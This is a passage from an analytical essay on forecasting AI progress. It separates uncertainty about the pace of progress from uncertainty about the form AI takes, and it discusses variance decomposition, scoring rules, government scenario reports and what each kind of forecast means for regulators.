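That is 22-fold growth. Averaging the two multiples, 11-fold and 116-fold, would instead give 42-fold, so the forecaster has to choose the scale first.

The mean is also a poor summary of the forecast. Suppose the ordinary error, meaning the error that remains even if the forecaster knows which form occurs, follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.8 doublings after 24 months. The chance of three to four doublings is then 33%. The chance falls to 6% for five to six doublings, but rises to 13% for six to seven. Publishing only the mean hides the two quite different futures on either side of it.

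To see how much of the uncertainty comes from form, split each outcome's distance from the overall mean into two parts. One is its distance from the mean for the form that occurred, and the other is the distance from that mean to the overall mean. Square the sum and average over all outcomes. The cross term disappears, because within each form the distances from that form's own mean average zero. What remains is the *law of total variance*:

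total variance = average variance within each form + variance of the means of the forms

With two forms, let p be the probability of the faster one and D its lead in doublings. Its mean lies (1 − p)D above the overall mean, and the slower form's mean lies pD below. The variance of the means is therefore:

p(1 − p)²D² + (1 − p)p²D² = p(1 − p)D²

After t months, D is t/3.5 − t/7, or t/7. If the ordinary error grows with the square root of time, its variance is 0.64 × t/24. So:

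total variance = 0.64 × t/24 + 0.21 × (t/7)²

| Months ahead | Mean doublings | Variance from ordinary error | Variance from form | Share from form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 49% |
| 12 | 2.2 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 66% |
| 24 | 4.5 | 0.64 | 2.47 | 79% |

The variance in a forecast from ordinary error grows in proportion to time, while the variance from not knowing what form AI will take grows with the square of time. In Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs, uncertainty about the drift, or average rate of change, also adds variance that grows with the square of time. A forecaster looking two or three months ahead can almost ignore new methods, but one looking two years ahead should spend most of the effort on them.

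The example exaggerates this somewhat because the new method starts immediately. If the method has a 30% chance of arriving during the 24 months, with every date equally likely, form accounts for about 59% of the variance instead of 79%.

### Scoring the two parts

A common way to score a forecast is the formula for a language model's loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower scores are better. This penalty splits exactly into a part for form and a part for pace:

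−ln P(form and pace) = −ln P(form) − ln P(pace, given that form)

For a continuous quantity such as the number of doublings, P is the height of the probability curve. Suppose the time horizon doubles six times in the 24 months:

| What happened | Penalty for form | Penalty for pace | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six doublings, with the new method | 1.20 | 1.27 | 2.47 |
| Six doublings, without it | 0.36 | 5.86 | 6.22 |

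In the case with the new method, the forecaster had thought the change unlikely but had a good idea of what it would do. In the case without it, the forecaster was right about form but badly underestimated the existing methods. A score based only on the combined forecast of doublings would be the same in both cases.

For this to work, someone has to decide, without looking at the pace, whether the new method has arrived. Otherwise, people will tend to call a method new whenever progress has sped up. Reasoning models meet this requirement because one can define them by how developers train them. Outsiders couldn't have judged Claude Mythos Preview this way, because Anthropic kept the reasons for its gains secret.

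The forecaster can also score only one forecast of pace each time, the one for the form that occurred. Rare changes of form are a particular problem. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Nuño Sempere imagines a world with a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe such as a pandemic. People who predict roughly 0% will usually have the better record for decades. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who says 2% gets a penalty of only about 0.02 for each quiet year, while one who says exactly 0% gets no penalty until the catastrophe, and then an infinite one. A forecaster who says 0.1% avoids the infinite penalty and could still look better than one who says 2% for a very long time.

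### Writing questions about only one of the two

A question tests only pace if its answer would be the same whichever method produced the result. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence for governments, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey with such a question. Experts gave AI models a 50% chance of scoring 55% on FrontierMath by 2027 and 75% by 2030, and a model of any design could count. A Metaculus question also tested only pace, asking how many points per dollar the best chip would deliver on a named graphics test at certain dates.

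Even a question like that needs a precise unit. Sempere notes that "operations per dollar" is ambiguous, because chips can do many more operations per second with 8-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones, and people disagree about whether multiplying and then adding counts as one operation or two. The dollars can be ambiguous too, because a chip maker may invest a billion dollars in an AI company that then spends the money on the chip maker's own chips.

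A question tests only form if its answer would stay the same when all progress ran twice as fast. Wu and colleagues came close when they asked which of four approaches would produce an advance, because they assumed the advance would happen. Cotra's ten tasks for 2026 don't meet the standard, because each had a deadline at the end of the year. But a forecaster could use the same tasks to ask whether AI will write a publishable mathematics paper before it organizes a child's birthday party. That question would still need a distant closing date, and it would be void if AI had done neither by then.

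Questions about form also have to allow for newcomers, which a list of today's leading laboratories would miss. Sempere's group instead counted any laboratory that had, within the past two years, done a training run at least a hundredth the size of the largest at the time. For a vague idea such as "a new kind of AI", Sempere suggests combining several overlapping questions into an index, though this takes more work.

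The most popular question, when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, mixes pace and form. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organization RAND, discusses a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, although the two phrases describe fairly similar machines. The review also separates the date when a capability first exists from the dates when people widely use it and when it changes society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

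Mixed questions can also make people seem to agree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters both give a 15% chance that a new training method will bring a month-long time horizon by the end of 2028. One might think the method has a 30% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of being good enough if it does. The other might put those probabilities at 75% and 20%. They disagree about both probabilities, but if the answer turns out to be no, nobody can tell from their shared 15% which of them had the better reasons.

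A forecaster can connect the two kinds of prediction without mixing them by asking a conditional question, which assumes that AI takes a certain form and asks about the pace. The RAND review recommends such questions because they can show policymakers how a forecast would change under different policies. The pilot study on threefold acceleration asked how likely the acceleration would be if AI outperformed researchers on month-long projects. The superforecasters' median was 8% in general and 18% given such AI. A superforecaster who held both views could give such AI at most a 44% chance of arriving, since 44% of 18% is about 8%. The experts' two medians hardly differed, so an expert who held both must either have been almost sure that such AI would arrive or have thought that its arrival would be little evidence about the pace. The two medians can come from different people, so these calculations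 are only a rough guide to what anyone believed.

### What scenarios leave out

Governments more often use scenarios, which are descriptions of several possible futures. Bengio and colleagues describe four for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They compare each with an older technology:

| Scenario | What AI is like in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
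| Slows | A useful assistant that can't robustly learn new skills | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Continues | An expert collaborator that can do month-long projects | Moore's law |
| Accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

The scenarios are named for their pace of progress, but each also includes a particular form of AI. For example, AI learns "on the job" to some extent in the scenario where progress continues, but not in the one where it slows. No scenario covers rapid progress in models that can't learn after their release.

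The scenarios come from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The paper fills some of these gaps by rating AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, vision and creativity, and by adding two variants to each scenario. If progress stalls, AI might still become better at solving problems in narrow fields, or better at monitoring its own work on simple errands. If progress continues, AI might be forgetful, or it might be able to work only on computers. These variants treat form as a separate question, though each covers only a few of the possible combinations.

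Hobbs and colleagues consider the future too uncertain to give their four scenarios probabilities, and say only that the evidence can't rule any of them out. Without probabilities, the scenarios can't be scored as forecasts, but later evidence can still count against one. For the stalled scenario, they assumed that time horizons would level off at twice their 2025 length, which gave four hours for software tasks in 2030. The paper came out in February 2026, and that same month METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR had changed its set of tasks in January, but that explains only part of the difference.

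The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) separates pace from other matters more clearly. Two of its scenarios have slower progress, two have continued progress, and one has rapid acceleration. But the scenarios that share a rate differ mainly in how people use AI and how it affects jobs and security, not in which methods or abilities appear. For an earlier edition, the office chose five uncertainties with two extreme outcomes each, which makes 32 combinations. It removed those that seemed incoherent, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. This is a sensible way to choose workshop material, but it doesn't show how likely any of the futures are.

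*Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, treats pace and form as a single choice. Either automated research produces rapid progress toward general-purpose agents, or progress levels off and companies build narrower tools. A planner using its five core scenarios could easily overlook rapid progress in narrow tools, which is roughly what a string of breakthroughs in mathematics and programming would be.

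The RAND review also groups experts by their views on form, and the groups expect different dates. People who think existing methods are sufficient tend to expect AGI by the early 2030s, while those who think deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. To turn these groups into a forecast, a forecaster would give each view a probability and then forecast the pace under each. The review doesn't do this. It recommends using forecasts to organize planning, as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. This approach justifies having a plan for an unlikely event, but deciding how much to spend on the plan still requires at least a rough probability.

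### Are the probabilities just made up?

The procedure assumes a 30% chance of a new method. Nobody knows whether that figure is right, but some conclusions don't depend much on it. At any probability from 10% to 50%, form accounts for between 62% and 82% of the variance at 24 months. The mean is more sensitive, rising from 3.8 doublings to 5.1 over the same range. A forecaster can report both results and show readers which one depends more on the assumed probability.

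A forecaster can also start from past changes of pace. The RAND review describes how Davidson estimated dates for AGI with variations on Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule, which in its basic form adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. Epoch AI's index shows one clear change of pace in five years, so the rule gives a probability of (1 + 1)/(5 + 2), or 29%, that another will occur in the next year, and about 46% that at least one will occur in the next two years. If Claude Fable 5.2 counts as a second change, the two-year figure is 64%. Compared with either two-year figure, 30% looks low.

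The paces in the example may also be too slow. According to the Government Office for Science, time horizons rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. That is 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one about every three months. Over the same period, the seven-month trend would have produced only 3.3 doublings, and the example's invented new method would have produced 6.6. Even the bottom of METR's range for the later figure, 5.3 hours, implies 6.3 doublings. A forecaster starting today would therefore have to consider whether the faster pace, rather than the seven-month trend, is now normal.

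Sometimes a forecaster can derive a pace from a model instead of guessing. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that time horizons depend on computing power and methods, and that researchers find better methods by using computing power for experiments. Because time horizons and computing power have both grown at steady rates, the model implies that if computing power grew half as fast, time horizons would too, doubling every 14 months instead of every seven. The calculation applies only to futures in which AI research doesn't speed itself up without more chips.

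### Changes that nobody listed

Sempere has a deeper objection. Probabilities work well when the truth is on the list of possibilities, and he suspects that in AI it often isn't. As evidence, he notes that most observers, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, failed to predict the rise of large language models.

The remainder in step 3 covers such cases, but the forecaster has to guess its pace. One option is to give that pace a very wide distribution. In the invented example, 10 of the old trend's 70 percentage points could go to a remainder with the same average pace but a standard deviation of 3.4 doublings, which puts everything from a standstill to twice the old pace within one standard deviation. The standard deviation of the whole forecast would then rise from 1.8 doublings to 2.1. Laplace's rule can help set the remainder's probability, because it counts past changes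 whether or not anyone foresaw them. If the rule gives a 46% chance of a change and the changes the forecaster can name add up to 30%, the remainder gets 16%.

Sempere thinks that switching to scenario planning could be even worse, because it may offer no way to notice that none of the scenarios is any good. Forecasters can notice this if they reserve some probability for a remainder, meaning any change not on their list. If the changes that occur keep falling into the remainder, the list was too short. The remainder can't show what was missing, however, and a forecaster who puts 90% in it has given up on predicting what form the changes will take.

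### When the scale stops working

The quantity in step 1 may become impossible to measure before the forecast ends. Starting from 12 hours, the seven-month trend reaches 129 hours after two years, and the hypothetical new method reaches almost 1,400. Both are far beyond the maximum of 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May 2026.

A forecaster can partly prepare for a test that can show only that the time horizon is above some limit. The score can then use the total probability the forecast gave to values above that limit. This still penalizes someone who predicted a plateau, but it can't distinguish a forecast of 129 hours from one of 1,400. The forecaster can also name a second measure in advance and say how to convert between the two. Choosing the second measure afterwards is riskier, because people may prefer whichever one makes their forecast look good.

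A change in the form of AI systems can make the scale used to measure their progress useless. If new systems mainly get better at work that only people can judge, a time horizon based on automatically scored tasks may barely move, and the forecast of pace could correctly predict a measure that no longer matters much.

### Which decisions need which forecast?

Deciding how often to test AI models mainly requires a forecast of pace. Suppose a regulator wants time horizons to double no more than once between tests. It should test every seven months if the old trend continues and every three and a half months if the hypothetical new method arrives. With annual tests, time horizons would grow 3.3-fold between tests on the old trend and almost 11-fold with the new method. If running extra tests is much less harmful than missing a dangerous change, the regulator should use the shorter interval,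 and it can do so without knowing what the new method would be.

The *International AI Safety Report* first appeared in January 2025 and needed updates that October and November because AI was advancing too quickly for an annual report. The RAND review warns that yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. Test designers can also use the pace of AI progress to estimate when they will need harder questions.

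Deciding what to test for and defend against requires a forecast of form. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Time horizons on software tasks could have grown just as fast without that danger. A smooth curve of overall progress is therefore of little help to a government choosing between defenses against engineered diseases and defenses against cyberattacks. Where the government can't predict which dangerous abilities will appear, it can test models for many of them before release and respond to those it finds.

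Preparing for job losses requires both kinds of forecast. Governments need years to expand unemployment insurance and retraining, so they have to know roughly how much time they have. They also have to know which workers to help, and AI that can work only on computers would threaten different jobs from AI that can control robots. According to the RAND review, participants' advice in 2024 war games varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

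Some investments are worth making under almost any forecast. The RAND review's examples include hiring technical experts and building the capacity to evaluate AI systems. Both would be useful whether transformative AI arrived in 2030 or 2050, and even if it came from methods unlike today's.
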